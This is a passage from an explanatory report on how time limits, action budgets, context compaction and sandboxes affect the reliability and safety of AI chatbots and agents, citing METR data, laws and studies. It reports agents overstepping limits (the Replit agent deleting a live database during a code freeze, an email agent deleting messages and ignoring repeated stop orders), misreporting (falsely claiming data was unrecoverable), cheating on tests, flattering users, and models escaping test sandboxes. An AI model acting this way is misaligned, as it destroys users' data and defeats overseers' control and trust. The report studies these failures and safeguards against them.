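The same question applies to agents over longer periods, and much of the debate about them starts from METR's data. METR gives agents software tasks and records how long each task takes a human expert. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which it succeeds half the time.

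The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. According to Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent may have a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured by the time a human would need. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive sample. If $T_{50}$ is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

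$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. This pattern would arise if tasks were made of many subtasks and failing any one of them ruined the whole task. That would also mean agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Under the model, the longest task an agent can complete 80 percent of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it can complete half the time, since $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.32$. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's data at the time, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the data were. He also found that his curve fit about as well overall as METR's, though his has one adjustable number and METR's has two.

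But the mismatch wasn't limited to one model. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80 percent horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons, where a constant hazard predicts about three times. In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a curve that lets the hazard change over time,

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k},$$

where $s$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if $k$ is 1, falls during the task if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Every model came out below 1, and so did humans, at about 0.37. Ord changed his mind within weeks. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote that agents probably do not have a constant hazard and put their typical $k$ at about 0.6.

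If $k$ is 0.6, the falling case in the table, splitting one long run into ten short ones would produce about 2.5 times as many failures. So an operator who cut agents off early and restarted them would make them less reliable. On this reading, an agent that has already worked for an hour has probably understood the task and is less likely to fail in the next minute.

Ord had already raised another explanation in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 50 percent chance of failure in every hour, and half are easy, with a 5 percent chance. In the first hour, 27.5 percent of all runs fail. Most of these are runs of hard tasks, so the remaining runs are mostly of easy ones. Of those remaining runs, 20.5 percent fail in the second hour, and 14.8 percent of the runs still left fail in the third. The overall hazard falls by almost half, although it stays constant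 within every task.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that time-horizon curves cannot separate these explanations. A curve with $k$ below 1 can come from a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of mixed difficulty, the fitted $k$ was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that Ord had found persuasive. Running each task more than once helps because it shows how much the tasks differ. An anonymous paper that Zhao discusses used repeated runs to correct METR's data for these differences and found values of $k$ above 1, which would mean that the hazard rises.

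Even that correction assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this in four preregistered experiments with two open-weight reasoning models. The models repeated the same kind of step, and Zhao compared their accuracy on identical opening steps when the task was short and when it was twice as long. Accuracy was lower in the longer task every time. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the prompt, which had longer lists to look things up in when the task was longer.

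If long tasks are harder from the first step, rather than agents getting worse as they work, then stopping an agent halfway doesn't help, but giving it a smaller task with a shorter prompt might. Zhao's tasks were artificial, so it is hard to know how large the effect would be in real software work, but the result undermines any confident claim about whether an agent's risk of failing at each step rises or falls.

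All of these analyses count failures to complete a task. An agent can fail without misbehaving, and it can also complete a task by misbehaving, which would count as a success in METR's horizon if nobody noticed. A falling failure rate therefore doesn't show that agents are misbehaving less. A more capable agent may pose a greater risk of misbehavior because it keeps going for longer.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model built for very long tasks took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had missed, and that its persistence gave it more opportunities to do so. More opportunities would lead to more unwanted actions even if the risk at each step stayed constant. But OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which suggests that the risk at each step rises, at least for breaking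 instructions that forbid something. After OpenAI trained the model to remember better, it stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gave no rates for any of these findings.

### Have newer models improved?

Models have become somewhat better at staying competent as conversations get longer, though they have improved much more at almost everything else. *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, published by The Decoder in February 2026, reports that the average loss fell from 39 to 33 percent when Laban's team repeated its experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks.

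Results are better on some narrower tests. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested whether models would keep declining to answer a medical question as the user suggested one wrong answer after another. Accuracy was lower than when the models saw all the options at once, by 29.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B, 16.8 for GPT-4o and only 2.3 for GPT-5.2.

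Developers can also train the problem away, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained five models to wait or ask for missing details instead of guessing. They then trained each model on its own answers to the same problems in single-turn form. On arithmetic problems, this closed 75 to 100 percent of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance. The models evidently already had the ability but failed to use it in conversation. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also reject the idea that models lose ability, and argue instead that models misunderstand what users mean. On either explanation, the drop in performance comes from a tendency that developers can correct, so a cap on conversation length is at best a stopgap.

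Most of the evidence that misbehavior has improved comes from OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports the company's claim that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95 percent reliable in longer and more difficult conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates meant to catch risks that emerge gradually. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52 percent in cases involving harm to others and by 39 percent in cases involving suicide and self-harm. These figures suggest progress on the problem OpenAI described in August 2025. They don't include the rates of unsafe replies at turns 5, 50 and 200, which would show whether such replies still become more common as a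 conversation goes on.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an outside comparison of 16 models, covers newer models but not very long conversations. It tested for undesirable habits such as flattery, using the opening messages and later turns of real chats. Grok 4.7 did best and GPT-6 Astra came second, but even Grok broke at least one rule in 39 percent of conversations, compared with 32 percent of opening messages. All 15 models tested both ways had a higher figure for conversations, partly because a conversation contains several replies and any of them can break a rule. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell furthest in the rankings between opening messages and whole conversations, mainly because they flattered users and presented themselves as human far more often. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fourth on opening messages and fifth on conversations, so Anthropic seems to have reduced this weakness without limiting conversation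 length.

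## Do time limits and break reminders protect people who talk to chatbots for hours?

Microsoft capped the length of Bing's conversations because the chatbot misbehaved in long ones, but since 2025 companies and lawmakers have introduced time limits mainly to protect users. Someone who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day may see less of other people or come to depend on it, even if every reply is harmless. A time limit could reduce that harm directly. If the harm comes from bad replies, a time limit helps only by ending conversations before the chatbot gives those replies.

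No controlled trial seems to have tested whether break reminders or time limits help chatbot users. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from people who gave up AI altogether, surveys of people who use AI companions, and limits on video games.

### What OpenAI and Character.AI introduced

OpenAI began showing break reminders in ChatGPT on August 4, 2025, as it announced in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It uses a pop-up to tell users they have been chatting a while and ask whether this is a good time for a break. One of the pop-up's two buttons is labeled "Keep chatting". OpenAI didn't say how long a session must last before the reminder appears, and said it would keep adjusting the timing so the reminders felt natural.

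This reminder doesn't limit the model or the user. The user can click "Keep chatting" every time, and the model then continues with the same context. OpenAI also offers a stricter measure for teenagers. Parents who link their account to their child's can set "quiet hours" when ChatGPT is unavailable, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). Quiet hours limit the user, but they depend on the time of day, not on how long a conversation has lasted. The teenager also has to agree to link the accounts.

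Character.AI went much further. Its users, many of them young, talk to characters that other users have created. On October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit over the following weeks, according to Fortune (2025). Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the change affected about 10 percent of the app's 20 million users.

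Both of Character.AI's measures limit the user. The daily limit did little to keep conversations short, because a teenager could spend the full two hours in one conversation. The ban, like selective release, controls who can use the model but doesn't change how it behaves for everyone else.

Leaving the model unchanged is less of a weakness here than it was for Bing. Character.AI said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the chatting itself does harm, so would a model that never says anything inappropriate, and restricting access is a reasonable remedy. Retraining could make the characters less absorbing, but that would remove much of what people use the app for.

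The ban works only if Character.AI can tell who is under 18. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the app, says its age restrictions are weakly enforced because a child could easily sign up with a false age. The study also cites reports of teenagers using the app for up to seven hours a day. Character.AI announced a new age-checking system along with the ban, and the study's criticism seems to concern the older controls.

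### Correcting the replies instead

OpenAI has also tried to make ChatGPT's replies safer in long conversations, after acknowledging that its safety training may weaken in them. One method is to route the parts of a conversation that show signs of acute distress to a different model. OpenAI at first used reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. By October 2025, it was using GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting, because that model could respond faster.

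Routing a distressed person to a second model changes the replies they receive but doesn't correct the original model, which would answer as before if OpenAI turned the router off. The method works only if the second model handles distress better and the router detects the distress in time. OpenAI's account gives no figures for either.

OpenAI announced a second method, safety summaries, in May 2026. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT can consult them in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Without a note, a request in a new chat may look ordinary even if the user described a plan for self-harm the day before. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the notes and to recognize warning signs that build up within one conversation, so the update corrects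 the model as well as changing its context.

In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases involving harm to others. The tests behind the GPT-5.5 Instant results described earlier also covered risks spread across separate conversations. OpenAI did not publish the rates behind any of these percentages. An improvement of 50 percent could mean that safe responses rose from 20 to 30 percent of cases, leaving 70 percent unsafe, or from 60 to 90 percent, leaving 10 percent unsafe. The tests also used deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

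OpenAI evaluated the notes more than 4,000 times, and the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT unnecessarily wary of someone. In everyday chats, however, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

The main drawback of restarting a conversation is that the model loses any earlier sign that the user is in danger. Safety summaries could also fix this, if a company started a fresh conversation after a certain length and carried over only the safety notes. OpenAI's announcement does not describe this combination, but it seems more promising than either restarting without notes or letting the conversation continue indefinitely.

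### What the law requires

New York, California and China now require companion chatbots to show periodic reminders, and California will add time limits for minors in 2027.

| Law | In force | Who is covered | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 5, 2025 | All users of AI companions | A notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours |
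| California's SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Users the operator knows are minors | A reminder to take a break, at least every three hours |
| China's interim measures | July 15, 2026 | All users of services built around ongoing emotional interaction | A reminder about time spent, after every two hours of continuous use |
| California's SB 1119 | July 1, 2027, for its time limits | Users under 18 | Default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day |

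New York's notice does not have to mention taking a break. The notice at the start need not appear more than once a day, according to Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The legal site Mondaq points out that the law does not specify when one interaction ends and another begins. So an operator could argue that a short pause resets the three-hour clock. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

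California's SB 243 requires a break reminder only for users the operator knows are minors, according to the text published by the law firm Sidley. A July 2025 draft, as summarized by the California Assembly, would have required chatbots to disclose every three hours that they were artificial, whether or not the operator knew the user was a minor. LexBlog reports that the final law took effect on January 1, 2026.

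California's three-hour break reminder for known minors may soon disappear. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, including the reminder. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it probably takes effect on January 1, 2027, like most California laws signed this year. The replacement rules start on July 1, 2027. In between, California would require neither a break reminder nor a time limit for minors.

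From July 2027, operators that allow minors must by default end a continuous session after one hour and stop all chatting after two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the same protections to everyone, and can relax the limits only for people it actually knows are adults. The daily limit applies across all the companion chatbots an operator controls but not across operators, so a teenager who reaches it can continue with another company's chatbot.

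SB 1119 limits the user's time more effectively than it limits the model. If each exchange takes about a minute, a one-hour session contains 60 turns, twice the highest cap Microsoft is known to have set on Bing. The law does not specify how long a break must last. By default, operators must turn off the use of past conversations in new ones, but they can let users aged 16 or older continue a stored conversation. A 17-year-old could apparently stop after an hour and then reopen the same chat with its context intact, so the break would not fix replies that had become worse because of that context.

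One provision does address the model directly. To give users aged 16 or older a chatbot with memory by default, an operator must have controls against the "degradation of the operator's child safety measures". The law names limits on multi-turn conversations as one possible control. Its definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety, so it appears to allow notes like OpenAI's safety summaries.

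China's measures cover services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools, among others. The two-hour reminder applies to every user, according to the full text in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation. Just Security also reads the reminder as applying regardless of age. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead describes it as a duty toward users who show signs of dependence. In the full text, the separate duty toward those users is to warn them prominently that the content comes from AI. For minors, operators must provide a special mode with optional time limits, but the measures do not say how long those limits should be.

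Penalties differ more than the intervals do. China's fines for breaking the measures reach 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in serious cases, or twice that if someone's life or health is harmed. California can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of SB 1119 and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation affecting 1,000 children could cost an operator $5 million. But Chinese authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which may worry it more than a fine.

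### Does less time with a chatbot help?

Some evidence suggests that giving up AI makes people less lonely. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared people who stopped using AI with a control group. The benefit was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts (β = −0.109, p = 0.021; negative values mean a greater reduction in loneliness), but it did not depend on how much time people normally spent with AI each day (β = 0.002, p = 0.965).

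The second result suggests that daily time limits may miss some of the people who would benefit most from using AI less. These limits are based on the assumption that the heaviest users have the most to gain from cutting back. The result doesn't refute that assumption, because participants reported their own hours and stopped completely instead of cutting back.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. A time limit could plausibly reduce this harm by leaving more time for friends. But the study was observational, so some people may have turned to chatbots because their social lives were already getting worse. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants completed the second survey, though the researchers adjusted for dropout.

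A randomized trial gives some reason to doubt how addictive companion chatbots are. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. But ten minutes a day is far below the amount of use that would trigger any of the laws, so the trial is weak evidence about people who chat for hours.

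Limits on video games are the closest well-studied comparison. In November 2019, China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023) examined about 7 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion accounts and found no evidence that heavy play had become rarer. After the rule took effect, an account was 1.14 times as likely as before to show heavy play in a given week, an increase the researchers considered too small to matter. Their data did not include players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a drop among minors. Still, a legal limit on hours evidently doesn't guarantee a visible fall in heavy use, and a rule that lets users dismiss a pop-up is much weaker than China's.

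Reminders could also do harm. In a February 2026 opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that telling people a chatbot is not human may increase the distress of those who are already isolated. They thought such notices would do little for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. This is a serious objection to New York's notice, which tells most companion users something they already know, but it applies less to a plain suggestion to take a break. The paper reports no experiment, and according to Michigan State University (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo urge researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

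A company could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning users to get a break reminder, a notice that the chatbot is not human, or neither, and then comparing how long they chat and how they feel some weeks later. OpenAI said it would adjust its reminders over time, but its announcement included no such comparison.

### When people lose access

Sudden restrictions can hurt chatbot users, and those most likely to be hurt are the dependent users the restrictions are supposed to protect. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarizes a study, also led by Laestadius, in which Replika users reported intense feelings of loss when company policies or technical changes abruptly altered or ended their relationship with the chatbot. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how common this reaction was.

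In teenagers' accounts from *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of reliance on companion chatbots, some users supported stronger protection for minors but objected to abrupt, total restrictions. One wrote that many teenagers used the apps for comfort, creativity and getting through difficult moments, not mainly for sexual content. Another stopped using a platform after it asked for a face scan to verify age, because they worried about exposing personal information. These users valued the apps, so their accounts are better evidence of what a ban takes away than of whether it does more good than harm.

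Character.AI gave its teenage users less than four weeks' notice before cutting them off, and reduced their daily allowance during that time. A gradual reduction may be easier on a dependent user than an overnight cutoff, but nobody seems to have compared the two. China's measures come somewhat closer to the targeted restrictions the users in the study wanted. They forbid virtual partners and virtual relatives for all minors but allow other companion services, with a parent's consent for those under 14.

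## What do action budgets and context limits do to an agent?

By the time a limit stops an agent, the agent may already have changed files, a database or someone's inbox, whereas a time limit that ends a chat cuts off the user's access to the chatbot for a while. How well a limit protects people therefore depends on what the agent can do before the limit takes effect.

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the task, then either answers or proposes a tool call, such as opening a file or running a command. Ordinary software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model proposes its next call based on that result. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

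Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents the software behind its coding agent Claude Code, gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. On the first pass through the loop, the model runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second, it reads the code. On the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and on the fourth it reports that they pass. Anthropic calls each pass a "turn", which is much less than all the work between two human inputs.

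### Where each limit acts

A step limit ends the run after a set number of passes. In Anthropic's example, a limit of two would have let the agent read the code but not edit it. A spending limit ends the run once the model's responses have cost a set amount. Anthropic recommends a budget for agents in production but sets neither limit by default, so the agent continues until the model stops calling tools. An older version of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, stops after 100 steps by default but has no default spending limit.

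A token budget limits how many tokens an agent can use. In a design described in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026), the software checks the remaining budget before each call to the model and records the tokens used after it. A time limit depends only on elapsed time. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours to reproduce a machine-learning paper, because scores in earlier tests with a 36-hour limit had mostly leveled off within the first few hours.

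An automatic stop after repeated errors depends on what the agent is doing rather than how much it has done. By default, OpenHands halts an agent when the same action fails three or more times, or when the agent alternates between the same two actions for six or more cycles. These checks catch a stuck agent but miss one that is successfully doing the wrong thing.

A step limit restricts an agent less than its number suggests, because one step can include several tool calls, and a single command can contain a loop that changes thousands of files. In Anthropic's software, the step count also restarts when the agent starts on a new user message, so a limit of 20 steps allows up to 200 over ten messages. The spending total carries over between messages until the user clears the conversation.

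Spending can slightly exceed its cap, because the software can calculate a response's cost only after the response arrives. If the cap is $B$, the most expensive response costs $c$, and any helper agents still running spend $s$ before they stop, the total can reach $B + c + s$. In an example from Docker's documentation for its agent software, a run spent $0.0312 against a limit of $0.03.

A cap can also stop the agent at a bad moment. In Anthropic's example, a limit of three passes would have stopped the agent after it changed the code and reran the tests, but before it reported to the user. An agent that runs out of budget halfway through moving a company's data to a new system could leave the data in a worse state than if it had never started.

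Many of these caps exist to save money. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* presents step and dollar caps as a way to control runaway costs, and OpenHands describes its automatic stop as protection against endless loops and wasted resources. Yu puts token budgets under cost management, and limits on an agent's files, commands and network access under security. A cap meant to save money can still prevent some harm, but it isn't evidence that the developer was thinking about safety, and it may not stop a harmful action that costs almost nothing, such as deleting a folder.

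### What a budget guarantees

Suppose an agent can take at most $n$ actions and no single action can cause a loss greater than $\ell$. The total loss $L$ is then at most

$$L \le n\ell.$$

This holds whatever the model's dispositions are. But the loss also can't exceed $V$, the value of everything the agent can affect, so the full bound is

$$L \le \min(n\ell, V).$$

The budget lowers this bound only if $n$ is smaller than $V/\ell$. If one action can destroy everything, $\ell$ equals $V$, and even a budget of one action allows a total loss.

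In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes code from users' descriptions. The agent deleted the app's live database while all changes were supposed to be frozen, Fortune (2025) reported. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and the agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes.

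The agent had direct access to the live database and could delete all of it in one action, so cutting its budget from 50 actions to one would not have lowered the largest possible loss. If each action could have deleted only one record, a budget of 50 actions would have limited the loss to 50 of about 2,400 records, or 2 percent.

A budget small enough to make the deletion unlikely would also have made the agent useless. SaaStr had worked with it for more than 100 hours over nine days, which at one action a minute is more than 6,000 actions. Splitting them into 120 tasks of 50 actions each would not have helped, since the agent could have deleted the database at any point in any task.

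The freeze failed because it was only instructions to the model, and the software would still run a destructive command if the model proposed one. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent said it had panicked after its database queries came back empty. That explanation deserves little weight, because the same agent told him he could not restore the data, and he then restored it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one. He also promised better tools for undoing changes and a planning-only mode for the agent. None of these measures caps the number of actions the agent can take. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy.

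Separating the databases reduces $\ell$, the largest loss from one action, to roughly zero for the live data, so the agent can take thousands of actions without putting that data at risk. Better recovery tools also reduce $\ell$, because only data that nobody can restore is lost for good. Lemkin's lasting loss was small because the data could be restored, but he believed the agent and nearly didn't try.

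Replit's approach still leaves the agent one way to change the live database. If the agent removes a column or table from the development database, the same change reaches the live one when the user publishes a new version of the app. Replit flags changes that could delete data and waits for the user to approve them. The protection then depends on the user reading the warning, but this is still much safer than letting the agent delete live data directly.

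### How an agent loses its instructions

An agent that reaches its context limit keeps working, unlike one that exhausts its action budget. Every file it opens and every result it receives takes up space in the context window. When the window is nearly full, typically at 90 to 95 percent, most coding agents perform "compaction", in which the model summarizes the work so far and the software replaces the older text with the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives anything the summary leaves out.

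This is a problem for safety instructions, which users often give once, at the start. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported a case on February 23, 2026. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". In her account, quoted by Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The summary omitted her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. She told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., but it continued. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she had to shut it down from the computer it was running on.

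Compaction probably contributed, but it doesn't explain everything. Yue's messages telling the agent to stop were new, so an earlier summary could not have removed them. She had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, and thought she might have missed one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had not yet figured this part out.

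Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the case into an experiment. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, an inbox and tools for listing, reading and deleting emails. They asked it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told to. After compaction, they sent a scripted message, such as "continue", that asked the agent to go on but did not authorize any deletions.

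Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. From the reported counts, it did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the instruction (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8 percent).

The comparison of sessions before and after compaction is imperfect because the message to continue came only afterwards, and the agent may sometimes have taken it as permission. The difference between 37 and 8 percent is more convincing, since every session in both groups included such a message. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, possibly in part because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam.

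Stronger models lose instructions too, though less often. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summary prompt asked the model to keep the user's constraints, but summaries still omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Omissions rose from about one rule in the first summary to about two in the tenth, because each summary builds on the previous one.

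Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions, in which summaries kept 81 percent of users' instructions. Wang and colleagues found an average of 17 percent, but they inserted instructions into long texts and mostly used smaller models to summarize them. In the Claude Code sessions, summaries dropped 6 percent of instructions about what to build but 37 percent of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition.

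A developer who looks only at task scores could easily miss that compaction has removed a rule. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same however early the researchers triggered compaction. The agent can reread its files to find its progress again, but it can't reread a rule that appeared only in the conversation.

It isn't clear whether compacting earlier would help. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, summaries kept about 90 percent of instructions when the text was 10,000 tokens long and far fewer at 100,000. But compacting earlier means summarizing more often, and each summary can lose something.

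Keeping the rules outside the summary is more promising. Wang and colleagues used a small model to pick out the user's rules as they came in, and added the list to every summary. This kept more than 90 percent of the rules. Compliance on two-choice questions rose from about 54 percent, close to chance, to between 93 and 96 percent. Anthropic's documentation similarly recommends putting lasting rules in a file that the software adds to every request.

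Both methods still rely on the model to follow the rule it is given. Anthropic's software can also block particular tools, or run a check that rejects a tool call before it takes effect. The check runs outside the context window, so summarizing the context can't remove it. If Yue's agent had been able to read and label emails but not delete them, it couldn't have deleted any even after it lost her instruction.

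### Do limits make a model cut corners?

Limits can also affect how well a model works and how long it keeps trying. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 out of 1 on reproducing research papers when Salle and colleagues triggered compaction (replacing earlier context with a summary) at 160,000 tokens, and about 0.60 when they triggered it at 260,000 or more. They could not tell whether newer models write better summaries or have had more practice at continuing from them.

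Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early as it approached its context limit, a behavior some people call "context anxiety". Compaction did not fully solve this, according to Anthropic, because it doesn't let the agent start fresh. Engineers instead had the software clear the context and start a new agent with a handoff note. This worked, but it used more tokens, took longer, and depended on the note containing everything the next agent needed.

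Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when the company used the same setup with Claude Opus 4.5, the early finishes disappeared and the resets became "dead weight". The context limit had triggered early finishes in Sonnet 4.5, but the results with Opus 4.5 show that such a limit doesn't always cause them. Developers who change models should therefore retest whether their old limits and workarounds are still useful.

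In Salle and colleagues' programming tests, cheating began before the first compaction, so rules lost from the summary cannot explain why it started. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely reached compaction, yet it cheated in most of its runs. The researchers suggest that cheating may instead cause the rules to be lost, since a model that is already breaking a rule may have little reason to include that rule in its summary.

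These results provide little evidence about tight action budgets, which could plausibly make cheating more tempting. An agent with a failing test and five actions left may have too few to fix the code but enough to edit the test. A smaller budget gives the agent fewer opportunities to misbehave, but that helps only if the chance of misbehavior per action doesn't rise proportionally. If halving the budget doubled that chance, the expected number of incidents would stay the same, and the agent would have fewer actions to do its work.

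A developer could measure how budgets affect cheating by giving the same tasks to agents with different budgets, telling only some of them how much they have left, and counting how often each group cheats. If the agents that know their budget cheat more, hiding it might reduce cheating. But an agent that doesn't know its budget is about to run out cannot plan to leave the work in a safe state.

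## How do sandboxes and access limits work, and do they hold?

A sandbox uses software to limit what an agent can reach across a whole computer, as Replit did for its live database. The limits apply whatever the model proposes. In 2026, however, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organizations' systems from test environments that both companies had believed were sealed.

### Files, commands and network connections

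Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs on a computer. When the sandbox is on, the software around the model starts each command inside limits that the operating system enforces, as Anthropic explains in its documentation. Suppose the agent runs a project's tests, and one test script tries to change a file elsewhere on the computer and then send data to an unfamiliar website:

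1. The operating system checks every file the script tries to change. By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, so the change fails.
2. The script is a separate program from the command that started it, but it inherits the same limits. Otherwise an agent could get around them by having one program start another.
3. The script can't connect to the internet directly. Anthropic routes its requests through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that compares the website's name with a list of allowed ones. If the name isn't on the list, the user normally decides whether to allow the connection.

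The file and network limits depend on each other. A command that can write anywhere could change the sandbox's settings and give itself more access on the next run. Reading is less restricted than writing by default, so a command with unrestricted internet access could send private documents to anyone.

Developers can also block particular commands by name. This is a weaker limit, because a script can start the same program without its name appearing in the command the agent submits.

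Other products isolate the agent more from the user's computer. Claude's chat app runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files, according to InfoQ (2026). Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs in a full virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system (Willison, 2026).

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs with network access off by default, according to the company's *Agent approvals & security*. In the cloud version, a setup phase can use the network to install the software a task needs, and the agent starts only afterwards. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI lets it connect to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

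### Why a check outside the model is stronger than an instruction

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, give the central argument for limits of this kind. They build agents that test clients' systems for security weaknesses, so an agent that wanders onto another company's server is a serious problem. Let $D$ be the set of targets the agent has permission to reach. For every action $a$ that the model proposes, software outside the model computes

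$$g(a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the target of } a \text{ is in } D,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and runs the action only if $g(a)=1$. The chance that an out-of-scope action runs is then zero for any model, including one that an attacker has taken over completely, because the model can only propose actions. Operating-system designers have long used the same argument for programs they don't trust.

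The argument has three premises:

- Every action passes through the check.
- The scope $D$ is written correctly.
- The checking software has no flaw that a model could use to get around it.

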